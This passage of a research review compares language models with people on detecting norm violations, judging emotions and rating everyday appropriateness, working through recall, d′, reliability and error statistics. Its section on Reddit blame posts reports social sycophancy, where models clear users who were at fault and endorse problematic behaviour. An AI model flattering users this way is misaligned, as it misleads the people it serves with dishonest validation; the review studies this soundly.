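recall on adherence = 2 × accuracy − recall on violations

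On Moral Stories, the decision tree with all 22 scores had 78% accuracy and 81% recall on violations, which implies 75% recall on adherence. On Social Chemistry, the tree with the seven rule scores had 82% accuracy and 87% recall on violations, which implies 77% recall on adherence. Both trees recognised violations more often than adherence. For the tree with all 22 scores on Social Chemistry, the reported 89% accuracy and 84% recall on violations would imply a higher recall on adherence, 94%, but at least one of the figures reported for that tree is probably wrong.

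A classifier may have higher recall on violations because it recognises them better, or just because it answers "violation" more often, whatever the text. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each text gives the classifier some amount of evidence of wrongdoing. Violations give more evidence on average than other texts, but the two groups overlap. The classifier answers "violation" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Its sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages, and its bias towards either answer depends on where the threshold lies.

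If the evidence in each group follows a normal curve of the same width, the two recall figures are enough to calculate the sensitivity, *d′*. For the tree with 87% recall on violations and 77% on adherence, the false-alarm rate is 23%, and

*d′* = *z*(0.87) − *z*(0.23) = 1.13 − (−0.74) ≈ 1.9

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area below it. A sensitivity of 0 would mean that the classifier cannot tell the groups apart. A threshold halfway between the two averages would give the same recall, about 82%, for both groups. The actual threshold was about 0.2 units lower, which slightly favoured "violation". If it had been 0.2 units above the midpoint, the classifier would have recognised 87% of adherence and 77% of violations with the same sensitivity. The position of the threshold is therefore enough to explain the ten-point gap.

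### A newer test with stories and comics

A more recent study, *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026), seems to support the idea that models are more accurate on violations. It tested five models that process both images and text on five familiar norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. For each norm, GPT-4o wrote six short stories and turned them into four-panel comics. Someone followed the norm in two stories and broke it in three. In the sixth, which tested a metanorm, a bystander punished others for failing to react to a violation.

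The models answered eight questions about every story, such as what the norm was, whether anyone broke it and whether anyone scolded the violator. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% of its answers correct on the text stories and 92.5% on the comics, or 3 and 18 mistakes out of 240 answers each. Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92% and 77% correct.

Across all five models and both formats, median accuracy was 95.8% for stories with a violation, 90.6% for stories with adherence and 75% for the metanorm stories. The difference between violation and adherence was statistically significant. However, these figures combine all eight questions, so they do not measure how often the models recognised violations or adherence. A model could lose points on an adherence story by failing to notice that someone in a comic was praising the character, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the models found praise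 hard to see in the images. They do not report how often the models saw a violation in a story that had none, so their results cannot show whether the models were better at detecting violations or more inclined to report them.

### When the model does not know the rule

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in *NormAd*, which tested models on about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. According to the rule for Egypt, he should have left a little food. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 generally did better on stories where a character followed the local norm than on stories where someone broke it. Rao and colleagues suspect that the models have a general tendency to agree. Two people who read 480 of the stories along with the relevant rules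 also did better when the norm was followed, but their gap was smaller, with 96% accuracy on adherence and 92% on violations.

In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with seven models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one part, they used only the 943 stories in which someone followed the norm and the 875 in which someone violated it, and required a yes or no answer on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The models saw either the exact rule or only the name of the country. The table shows the share of each kind of story that the models judged correctly.

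| Model | Adherence, rule given | Violation, rule given | Adherence, country only | Violation, country only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99% | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 100% | 91% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92% | 99% | 80% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 86% | 97% | 55% |
| Gemma-4B | 96% | 98% | 94% | 49% |
| Ministral-3B | 59% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

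Five of the seven models did better on violations than on adherence when they were given the rule, although the gap was tiny for Gemini. When they were given only the country, five did better on adherence. The same model can therefore show either pattern on the same stories, depending on whether it is given the rule. If a model has not learned that guests in Egypt should leave some food, nothing else in the story about Michael indicates a violation, so it will call his behaviour acceptable, just as it would for a guest who followed the custom. Its recall on adherence stays high because "acceptable" is its default answer.

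Ministral-3B has the opposite default. Given only the country, it caught nearly every violation but also rejected 90% of the stories in which people behaved properly. It would rank first on violations alone, but its Youden's J was 0.10, the lowest of the seven. Gemini scored 0.88 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.57. These two newer models differed most clearly on gift customs. Luna accepted 19 of the 22 gift violations in Latin America, while Gemini accepted one.

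### Blame on Reddit

Which way a model leans can also depend on how researchers ask the question. *SOCIALGAZE* (Vijjini, Menon and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,500 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters had blamed the narrator in 16% of them, but GPT-3.5 blamed the narrator in 51%. It called one narrator's refusal to push an elderly man's wheelchair across the street selfish, although the narrator was vomiting blood and walking to hospital with two small children.

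Vijjini and colleagues then had the model give its verdict only after summarising each post and listing what the narrator and the other people had done. The share of narrators it blamed fell to 24%, much closer to the human figure, but its recall, averaged over blameworthy and blameless narrators, hardly changed, rising from 64.9% to 65.8%. These figures imply that GPT-3.5 at first correctly blamed more than three quarters of the narrators at fault and cleared only about half of the others. With the new prompt, it correctly blamed about half of those at fault and cleared about four fifths of the rest. The new prompt mostly made the model less likely to blame narrators, and did little to improve how well it distinguished those at fault from the rest. Its F1 score, averaged over the two groups, still rose from 52 to 63, largely because most narrators in the collection were blameless.

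The model became even more lenient when the prompts were in the first person, with "my narrative" and a question about whether "I" was in the wrong. It blamed only 10% of narrators and gave no verdict on another 25%. This may help explain why Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, found that models leaned towards forgiveness on posts from the same forum. They presented the posts as requests from a user, and used 2,000 in which the top comment blamed the writer and 2,000 in which it did not. When the top comment had blamed the writer, eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared the writer 42% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 18% to 65%. In one post, visitors to a park without bins had hung their rubbish on a tree. GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up, whereas the commenter pointed out that visitors should take their rubbish home.

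Cheng and colleagues call this behaviour social sycophancy, meaning that a model protects the user's self-image too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports that models endorsed users' behaviour too often on such posts, and that they endorsed 47% of the actions in a separate set of descriptions of problematic behaviour. A model that clears the writer may still have recognised the violation, since its training may have made it reluctant to criticise users. However, Rai and colleagues found that models expect too much punishment when they predict how onlookers will react, so models are not lenient in every task.

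### Telling better recognition from a change of lean

A prompt can also improve sensitivity. *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople (2025)* gives complete error counts for models that judged 150 counselling replies, 88 of them unethical. The replies concern professional ethics, which is narrower than everyday norms. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o flagged 7 of the 88 unethical replies and 4 of the 62 ethical ones, barely better than guessing. With a prompt called Chain-of-Ethic, it flagged 61 unethical replies and 2 ethical ones, raising its Youden's J from about 0.02 to 0.66.

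The same change of prompt also increased the number of violations GPT-3.5 caught from 36 to 71. But its false alarms rose from 14 to 39 of the 62 ethical replies, and its Youden's J stayed at 0.18.

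## Emotion vignettes given to newer models and to people

The 25 vignettes in the 2023 study gave only modest evidence that a classifier could distinguish equally unpleasant emotions, such as guilt and anger. Later studies tested newer models on hundreds of vignettes or thousands of real posts, and most also collected answers from people.

### How appraisal studies work

According to appraisal theories, people feel different emotions because they evaluate situations differently. To study this, researchers ask people to imagine or remember a situation and rate it on a fixed set of questions, such as how pleasant it was, how fair it was and who was responsible for it. They average the ratings for all the situations that go with an emotion to get its profile, then compare profiles to see which questions separate them.

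Suppose the owner of the 5 am blender and the neighbour upstairs both rate the incident on a scale from 1 to 11. The owner gives 10 for "I was responsible" and 2 for "someone else was responsible", while the neighbour gives 1 and 11 (these numbers are invented). Both find the incident unpleasant, but the owner's answers are typical of guilt and the neighbour's of anger. People who feel ashamed often hold themselves responsible too, so these two questions distinguish anger from guilt and shame, but not guilt from shame. On Sznycer's account, distinguishing guilt from shame would require asking whether other people now think less of the owner.

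Language models can answer the same questions. If a model has learned only valence, its ratings of responsibility should be about the same for guilt and anger.

### Clearer categories in models than in people

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University compared models with people in detail in *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026). They built CoRE, a set of 270 everyday scenarios for 15 emotions, including guilt, shame, pride, anger and contempt. They started with situations that participants described in a 1985 study by Smith and Ellsworth, then used GPT-4o to write more. Annotators and team members checked and edited the scenarios so that each clearly suggested its emotion. The 17 appraisal questions also come from the 1985 study.

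The researchers recruited 72 adults in the United States, who each rated 30 scenarios. After they dropped participants who failed attention checks or skipped too much, 41 people remained, with an average of 3.7 ratings per question for each scenario. Eight models rated all 270 scenarios. Each scenario began "Imagine that you recently" and ended with the name of the emotion to imagine feeling. Because the scenario includes the emotion, the main test shows how people and models evaluate a situation in which they feel guilty, for example, and not whether they can recognise guilt.

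The researchers then trained a simple classifier to work out the emotion from the 17 ratings alone. They scored it with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 15 emotions, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Guessing would score about 0.07. The classifier scored 0.26 with people's ratings and between 0.63 (QwQ 32B) and 0.80 (Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Glimmer 30B) with models' ratings. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings gave 0.74.

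Shame was hard to separate from guilt. The classifier mislabelled 47% of the shame scenarios as guilt when it used people's ratings, and 23% when it used models' ratings. None of the 17 questions is about how other people see the person, so the ratings may lack the information that best distinguishes the two emotions.

Responsibility separated emotions more clearly in the models' ratings than in people's. The researchers grouped the emotions by whether the person, someone else or circumstances were responsible. In people's ratings, emotions from different groups were only 1.06 times as far apart as emotions from the same group, a difference that could be due to chance. For the models, the figure was between 1.11 and 1.19. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions were about as distinct for people as for models. The models' ratings therefore reflect more than whether an emotion is pleasant, and they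 follow the textbook contrast between guilt and anger more closely than people's ratings do.

The researchers also compared how much the ratings varied within and between emotions. They treated the scenarios for each emotion as a cloud of points in a space with 17 dimensions, and measured how far the points in one cloud would have to move to form another. From these distances they calculated a separation ratio:

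separation ratio = average distance between two emotions / average distance between two random halves of one emotion

A ratio of 1 would mean that two emotions differ from each other no more than two halves of the same emotion do. The ratio was 1.29 for people and between 1.90 and 2.53 for the models.

### How much the small number of raters explains

An average of 3.7 ratings is noisy. The reliability of these averages was 0.44, which means that only about 44% of the variation between them reflected real differences between scenarios. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* ratings:

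reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Here *r*, the reliability of a single rating, is about 0.18. The study would have needed about 19 people per scenario to reach a reliability of 0.80.

The researchers checked in two ways whether this noise could explain their results. First, they estimated how the human separation ratio would change with more raters. It rose from 1.09 with one rater per scenario to 1.29 with all of them, and they calculated that it would reach 1.39 with an unlimited number, still well below the lowest ratio for a model. They then added noise to the models' ratings to match the uncertainty in people's averages.

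| | People | Eight models | Eight models with added noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Macro-F1 | 0.26 | 0.63–0.80 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Separation ratio | 1.29 | 1.90–2.53 | 1.51–1.80 |
| Average distance between two models, or between two groups of people | 4.14 | 2.37 | 3.76 |

In this second check, noise explains about 27% of the average gap in macro-F1, but more than half of the gap in the separation ratio for every model. The difference between people and models is probably real, but much smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

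The last row shows whether models agree with one another about each emotion more than people do. Adding noise removes almost four fifths of the difference, and the amount added may still be too small, because the researchers had divided the 41 participants into eight groups of about five, and usually only one member of a group had rated a given scenario. The finding that models agree with one another more than people do is therefore the least secure of the three.

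Another problem is that nobody rated more than 30 scenarios, or about two per emotion, so the human profile for guilt combines many people's answers, whereas each model rated every guilt scenario. More raters would not solve this. The participants also appraised situations in their own consistent ways. When each person's scenarios were split randomly into two halves, the ways in which their ratings differed from other people's had a correlation of 0.66 between the halves. A single person who rated all 270 scenarios might therefore have clearer categories than the group. The researchers averaged over people to study differences between situations, and say that their conclusions do not extend to differences between individuals.

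The task was also much harder for the participants than for the models, which answered each question in a separate prompt. Each participant had to set 510 sliders, which allows about seven seconds per slider at the pilot study's median time of 60 minutes.

### When nobody names the emotion

In another part of the study, the researchers left out the name of the emotion and asked the models what they would feel. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, read the answers without seeing the scenario and picked the closest of the 15 emotions. Its choice matched the intended emotion 53% of the time on average, compared with about 7% for guessing. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Glimmer did best, at 57%.

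All the models had trouble with the same emotions. They matched the intended emotion at least three quarters of the time for guilt, pride, sadness, fear, disgust and frustration. But no model matched it in any of the contempt scenarios, or in more than 36% of the anger scenarios. The most common wrong answer was frustration. People can be frustrated by bad weather, but they are usually angry at someone they blame, so a model that replaces anger with frustration may lose the information that points to a norm violation.

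Still, the 47% is not a simple error rate, because the annotators only had to confirm that each scenario suited its emotion, and a scenario that suits anger may suit frustration just as well. The study also has no human figure to compare with the 47%, because the participants always saw the name of the emotion.

### Where in training the categories appear

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers have published checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. *Too Categorical to be Human* compares six checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. The first comes from pretraining, and the second from mid-training, a later stage in which the model learns from text chosen to include a lot of reasoning. The third is the finished base model, and the other three come from successive stages of post-training.

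The model's ratings of scenarios for the same emotion varied less than people's at every checkpoint. At the end of pretraining, different emotions were also less distinct in its ratings than in people's. The separation between emotions grew most during mid-training. Post-training made the model more decisive about which number to give, but hardly changed this separation or the variation within each emotion.

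This is evidence that post-training did not create the clear categories. The low variety after pretraining is harder to interpret, because a weak model that gives nearly the same number to every scenario would also show little variety and little separation. Mid-training also differs from reading ordinary text, since the developers chose the material to improve reasoning. Larger models may develop differently. This comparison used the checkpoints' answers, whereas Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5.

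### Tests with an answer key

Emotional intelligence tests use a set of right answers to score people's knowledge of emotions and how to manage them. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five established tests to DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT (4 and o1). All six are much older than the leading models of late 2026. Schlegel and colleagues report that the models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. The human figure comes from the tests' original validation studies, so people and models did not take the tests under the same conditions.

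The tests were already public, so the models may have been trained on some of the questions. This is less of a concern for the second part of the study, in which ChatGPT-4 wrote new questions for each test. In five studies, 467 people took part in comparisons of the new versions with the originals. The two versions were not statistically equivalent in clarity, realism or several other respects, but all the differences were small. People's scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46, so the new tests measured something related to what the originals measured but were not interchangeable with them.

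An answer key gives the best answer according to experts, a theory or most people, so a high score shows that a model can identify the expected emotion or response. A person who would feel something unusual in the situation and answers accordingly loses the point.

### Words that people chose for themselves

Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, judged models against people's own descriptions of their feelings. Their dataset, EXPRESS, has 33,679 Reddit passages in which the writers named an emotion they felt. The researchers hid the emotion words, which cover 251 emotions, and asked 14 models to restore them. The passages average 259 words, so they give far more context than a typical vignette.

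Without examples, the models found the writer's exact word between 5% (Flan-T5-large) and 32% (RoBERTa-base) of the time. GPT-4o found it 31% of the time, and 36% when given four examples from similar posts. Since "angry" and "furious" mean nearly the same thing, Shu and colleagues also compared words on ten yes-or-no features, eight for basic emotions and two for positive and negative sentiment. GPT-4o's word matched the writer's on all ten features 39% of the time, and 44% with similar examples. Asking the models to reason step by step made most of them worse.

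RoBERTa-base is a small model from 2019 that was trained to fill in missing words. It had no post-training, so its score is direct evidence that a model can learn a fair amount about people's emotion words from text alone. But it tied with the much larger GPT-4o, which suggests that scores on the test depend on practice at filling gaps as well as knowledge of emotions. Some of the later models may also have been trained on the original posts.

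Many errors were close to the writer's word. The three best chat models' most common substitution was "grateful" for "thankful", and "proud" for "pleased" was also common. These models overused "ashamed", while people tended to use words such as "embarrassed". A direct swap between those two is not among the 20 most common substitutions. The models could also misjudge how strong this kind of emotion was. One student, who had made a choking sound in class and heard people giggle, felt "humiliated", but the model answered "embarrassed". It also answered "embarrassed", a sensible guess, for a writer who was "scared" to admit enjoying a video game that others had criticised.

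To find out how plausible such answers are, Shu and colleagues showed three experts 213 passages in which GPT-4o's word differed from the writer's on at least one feature. The experts did not know which word was GPT-4o's. A majority preferred GPT-4o's word in 97 cases, preferred the writer's in 89, and considered both equally good in 5. In the other 22, all three experts gave different answers. The experts more often cited fit with the surrounding text when they chose the writer's word, and a definition or theory of the emotion when they chose GPT-4o's.

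Many of the model's mismatches were therefore reasonable readings of the passage. Agreement among the experts was also low, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the experts only chose between two words, which is easier than filling a gap, so their answers do not show how well people would do on the main task.

### What people in different cultures express

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 European American and Latin American participants from an earlier study. The participants had rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express various emotions, eight of them social, in four everyday situations. The social emotions were classed as "engaging" if they connect people, such as friendly feelings and guilt, or "disengaging" if they assert the individual, such as pride and anger.

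Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the opposite. Six models, including DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, answered as members of each group. All six favoured engaging emotions in both roles. This matched the Latin American pattern, but perhaps only because the models gave much the same answers for both groups.

When Bhattacharyya and colleagues made the models choose directly between an engaging and a disengaging emotion, only Gemini moved to the European American pattern, and only narrowly, choosing engaging emotions 45% of the time. They suggest that training assistants to be friendly may contribute to the bias. For the Latin American roles, all six models matched people better overall when prompted in English rather than Spanish.

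The models' answers also varied less than people's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of points used on the scale,

*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers at point *i*. *N* is 1 if all the answers are the same and 6 if they are spread evenly over the six points. The American participants averaged 4.94, compared with 2.79 for models playing Americans. For Mexico and Chile, the figure was 5.26 for people and about 3.3 for models. Making the models' output more random increased the variety significantly only for Qwen and DeepSeek, and Qwen then matched the human patterns less well.

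The comparison is demanding for the models because the human answers came from hundreds of people with different lives, whereas each model answered the same prompt 190 times, and that prompt specified only the cultural group. *Too Categorical to be Human* tested whether more background would help. Giving models a nationality made no detectable difference to their ratings. Giving them a personality, such as low agreeableness, made the ratings more varied but also moved them further from people's in 81% of the combinations of model and personality.

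*Tears or Cheers?* (2026) focuses on situations that evoke different emotions in different cultures. It has 10,962 items in seven languages. Language models were used to find likely cases, and people then supplied the final labels. Across the 17 multilingual models tested, consistency between languages was not associated with a good match to each culture.

### Emotions that break a norm

An emotion can itself break a social norm, as when a nurse is furious with a confused patient. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Rules in Language Models*, studied such norms with the Feeling Rules Atlas, a set of 1,320 vignettes covering six institutional settings, 12 roles, seven emotions and five levels of intensity.

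They tested six families of models in two ways. One was to ask directly whether the emotion was appropriate, inappropriate or dependent on the circumstances. The other was to compare the probabilities that the model assigned to alternative texts. In general, a comparison of this kind has the form

score = ln P(accepting text) − ln P(disapproving text)

In an invented example, a model gives the accepting text a probability of 0.02 and the disapproving text 0.05, so its score is ln(0.02/0.05), or about −0.92. The negative score means the model finds the disapproving text more likely, although it may still answer "appropriate" when asked directly. Fan and colleagues found such conflicts, which they call the endorsement–exposure gap. Models that seemed equally lenient in their direct answers could differ sharply on the indirect measure.

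Fan and colleagues interpret the gap between the two measures as a sign of hidden norms. That is possible, since post-training may teach a model to validate people's feelings without changing everything it learned earlier. But the indirect score can also depend on wording, because one phrase may be more common than another in the training text. The gap also doesn't show which measure is closer to what people consider appropriate.

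### The typical feeling, one person's feeling and the range of feelings

Suppose 100 people have each woken a neighbour with a blender. Fifty feel mainly guilty, 30 embarrassed and 20 annoyed about the thin walls (these numbers are also invented). A model that always answers "guilt" names the typical emotion but matches only 50 of the 100 people. Its effective number of different answers is 1, compared with 2.8 for the people.

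Another model might answer "guilt" half the time, "embarrassment" 30% of the time and "annoyance" 20% of the time. It would reproduce the range of feelings perfectly, but its chance of matching a particular person would be

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

This is lower than the 50% for the model that always outputs "guilt". To do well at both, a model needs information about the individual, such as whether the blender's owner already dislikes the neighbour.

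The emotional intelligence tests mostly measure knowledge of the typical answer, and the models' score of 81% is strong evidence that they have it. The models scored much lower on EXPRESS, which measures how often a model matches a particular person, although nobody knows how high a human reader would score. The models did worst at reproducing the range of people's answers, but those comparisons also depend most on how many people took part and what the models knew about them.

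The ability a model needs depends on its use. A program that looks for norm violations can do much of its work with typical emotions, because a norm concerns what a group generally approves of. A chatbot that comforts the owner of the blender has to work out what that person feels, and a researcher who wants to replace survey participants with a model needs it to reproduce the whole range of people's emotions.

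## Models and people compared on judging what is appropriate

Asking whether an act is appropriate tests knowledge of a norm more directly than asking what emotion it causes. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with 555 Americans on judging what is appropriate. One model came closer to the average American rating than any participant did. But the models and participants were asked different questions, which accounts for part of the models' lead.

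### 37 behaviours in 15 situations

The study pairs each of 37 everyday behaviours, such as laughing, flirting, belching and reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus, a church and one's own room. This gives 555 scenarios. A model therefore has to recognise that belching is generally rude and also judge how much worse it is at a job interview than in one's own room.

There were also 555 participants. Each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers told the models to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario, and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places. Each model answered five times per scenario, and the researchers averaged its answers.

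Estimates from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI retired in summer 2025, explained 89% of the variance in the average human ratings and differed from those averages by a mean of 0.68 points. Strimling and colleagues calculated the same mean error for each of the 555 participants, and all of them had larger errors. Because participants could only give whole numbers, they also rounded the models' estimates, and GPT-4.5 still had a smaller mean error than 553 participants.

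| Model | Variance explained | Mean error | People outperformed | Mean error, rounded | People outperformed, rounded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 | 89% | 0.68 | 100% | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–91% | 0.76 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.81 | 99.1% | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 0.87 | 98.0% | 0.95 | 96.0% |

GPT-5 explained more of the variance than GPT-4.5 but had a larger mean error. This is possible because the variance explained depends only on how closely the model's ratings and people's ratings rise and fall together. A model that rated every scenario one point too high would explain 100% of the variance and still have a mean error of 1. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a few ratings, such as 1.25, 6.75 and 8.75, unusually often, which limited how finely it could grade the scenarios.

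The human averages are slightly uncertain, with a median standard error of 0.32. If this uncertainty is normally distributed, even a perfect predictor of the underlying norm would appear to be off by about 0.8 × 0.32, or 0.26 points. This uncertainty therefore doesn't explain most of the models' error.

### The advantage of predicting an average

Suppose five housemates rate how appropriate it is to run a blender at 5 am, and each knows exactly what the others think. Their ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the average is 3. If asked to predict the average, all five would correctly answer 3. But their own ratings differ from it by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, or 1.2 points on average. A model that predicts 3.7 is off by 0.7, which is closer to the average than four of the housemates' own ratings, even though all five could predict the average more accurately than the model.

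The fifth housemate beats the model only because their opinion is average, and nobody is average about everything. If the housemates rate five scenarios with the same spread of opinions, and each housemate holds each position once, from strictest to most lenient, then everyone's mean error is 1.2. A model that always misses the average by 0.7 is therefore more accurate than all five.

The effect in the real study may be just as large. Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per scenario, so a standard error of 0.32 implies that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. On a normal curve, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations. Someone who knew every norm perfectly but gave their own opinion would therefore miss the mean rating by about 1.6 points on average, more than twice GPT-4.5's error. This figure is rough because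 ratings on a bounded scale do not follow a normal curve.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, state the general condition. On average, the squared error of one person's opinion equals the variance of opinions in the group. A model's squared error is the square of its bias (how far off it is on average) plus the variance of its answers. The model is therefore the better guide to the group's average whenever

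bias² + variance of the model's answers < variance of opinions in the group

If opinions have a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that always gave the same answer could be wrong by almost 2 points and still do better than a typical individual rating. Amin and colleagues tested this idea on 120 online comments by asking models what percentage of a group would find each comment toxic. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

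Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ but consider the comparison fair. They see a rating of appropriateness as more an estimate of a shared norm than a personal preference. For example, someone who loves singing on the bus may still give it a low rating because they know other passengers mind. If so, the housemates who answered 1 and 5 were both trying to state the same norm, and the difference between their answers reflects error.

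That is plausible for many scenarios, but one of the findings they cite also counts against it. Research on pluralistic ignorance shows that people try to work out what others think and sometimes get it wrong. A person can then privately accept a behaviour while believing that most people reject it, and their rating will depend on whether they report their own view or the one they attribute to others. The study did not ask participants which view they were reporting.

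The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), argued that the comparison is biased in favour of humans, because human answers define what is correct. This is true of the participants as a group, whose average is correct by definition, but a single participant benefits much less, because they have to match that average without aiming for it.

In a later study by the same research group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues gave 320 people and six models the same task of estimating the average ratings of the 555 scenarios. The models clearly outperformed the average person, so the difference in tasks cannot explain the whole lead. Many people gave extreme answers, as if a behaviour were simply right or wrong, although the question was about an average. Amin and colleagues also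 found that models predicted the percentages for online comments better than individual people given the same task. These results make a stronger case for the models than the original study did, although they are less dramatic than outperforming all 555 participants.

### The errors that models share

Strimling and colleagues list the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 was furthest from the human average, along with the other models' errors on them. The table shows six of the ten. A negative number means the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

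| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
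| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that three of the models rated "reading in church" too low because they interpreted it as reading a private book, while people took it to mean reading hymns, prayers or scripture with the congregation. GPT-5 rated it too high. "Reading in class" is also ambiguous, because a pupil may be reading the textbook or a comic. These errors may therefore reflect how the models interpreted a three-word phrase rather than a lack of knowledge about what people read in church.

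All four models were too strict about mumbling at the movies, perhaps because mumbling usually sounds like a fault, though in a cinema it is the least disruptive way to say something to a friend. All four were too lenient about kissing at the movies. Strimling and colleagues suspect that films and novels contain many romantic scenes in cinemas but rarely show other viewers complaining. Both explanations are guesses, since the researchers did not reword the scenarios or examine the training data.

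Across all 555 scenarios, the models' errors were positively correlated, with correlations ranging from 0.29 between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.60 between GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance variation in the human ratings contributes to these correlations, because every model will seem too strict on a scenario if the 40 or so people who rated it were unusually lenient. Given the standard error of the human averages, this probably adds only about 0.1 to each correlation.

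Correlated errors limit what anyone can gain by consulting several models. If each model's errors have variance *V* and any two models' errors have correlation *γ*, the variance of the error in the average of *k* models is

*V* × [*γ* + (1 − *γ*)/*k*]

The six correlations between pairs of the four models' errors average 0.49. Averaging the four models' estimates therefore multiplies the error variance by 0.49 + 0.51/4, or about 0.62, which reduces the typical error by only about a fifth (the square root of 0.62 is 0.79). An unlimited number of such models would reduce it by 30%. If four people made completely independent errors, averaging their estimates would halve the typical error.

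Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues found that averaging the estimates of several people improved accuracy a lot, while averaging those of several models improved it only a little. Combining people and models worked best, because the two groups made different mistakes. A company that checks one model's social judgments against another model's will therefore miss many errors that a few people would catch.

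### Earlier tests of social judgment

A situational judgment test describes a difficult situation, often at work, and asks what a person should do. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots such a test about teamwork. For each of twelve situations, the test-taker picks the best and worst of four possible actions. Ratings by 109 experts determine the right answers, which were not publicly available, so the chatbots could not have memorised them. Scores range from −24 to 24, and random choices average 0.

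Each chatbot took the test ten times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Microsoft Copilot 17.5, you.com's assistant 16.8, ChatGPT 14.5 and Google Gemini 13.9. The comparison group, 276 applicants for pilot training, averaged 14.2. The first three chatbots did significantly better than the applicants, and the other two did about as well. Mittelstädt and colleagues point out that such applicants tend to do better on tests like this than the general population, and that they took this one as part of a real selection process.

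Chatbots and applicants had the same task here, which makes the comparison fairer than the one with average ratings. But the chatbots again shared a weakness. In one of the twelve situations, no chatbot picked the best action in any of its ten attempts, although 59% of the applicants did. Mittelstädt and colleagues caution that a chatbot that can pick a good action on a test may not behave well itself. Häggström similarly says that the study of everyday norms measures whether models know norms, not whether they follow them.

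Understanding accidental violations also requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In a faux pas, for example, someone says something hurtful because they do not know a relevant fact. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used stories about such mistakes in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

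GPT-4 scored well below people on this test, although it matched or beat them on the study's other tests, such as recognising irony and hints. GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta that did worse than GPT-4 on most of the other tests, had a nearly perfect score. Strachan and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why.

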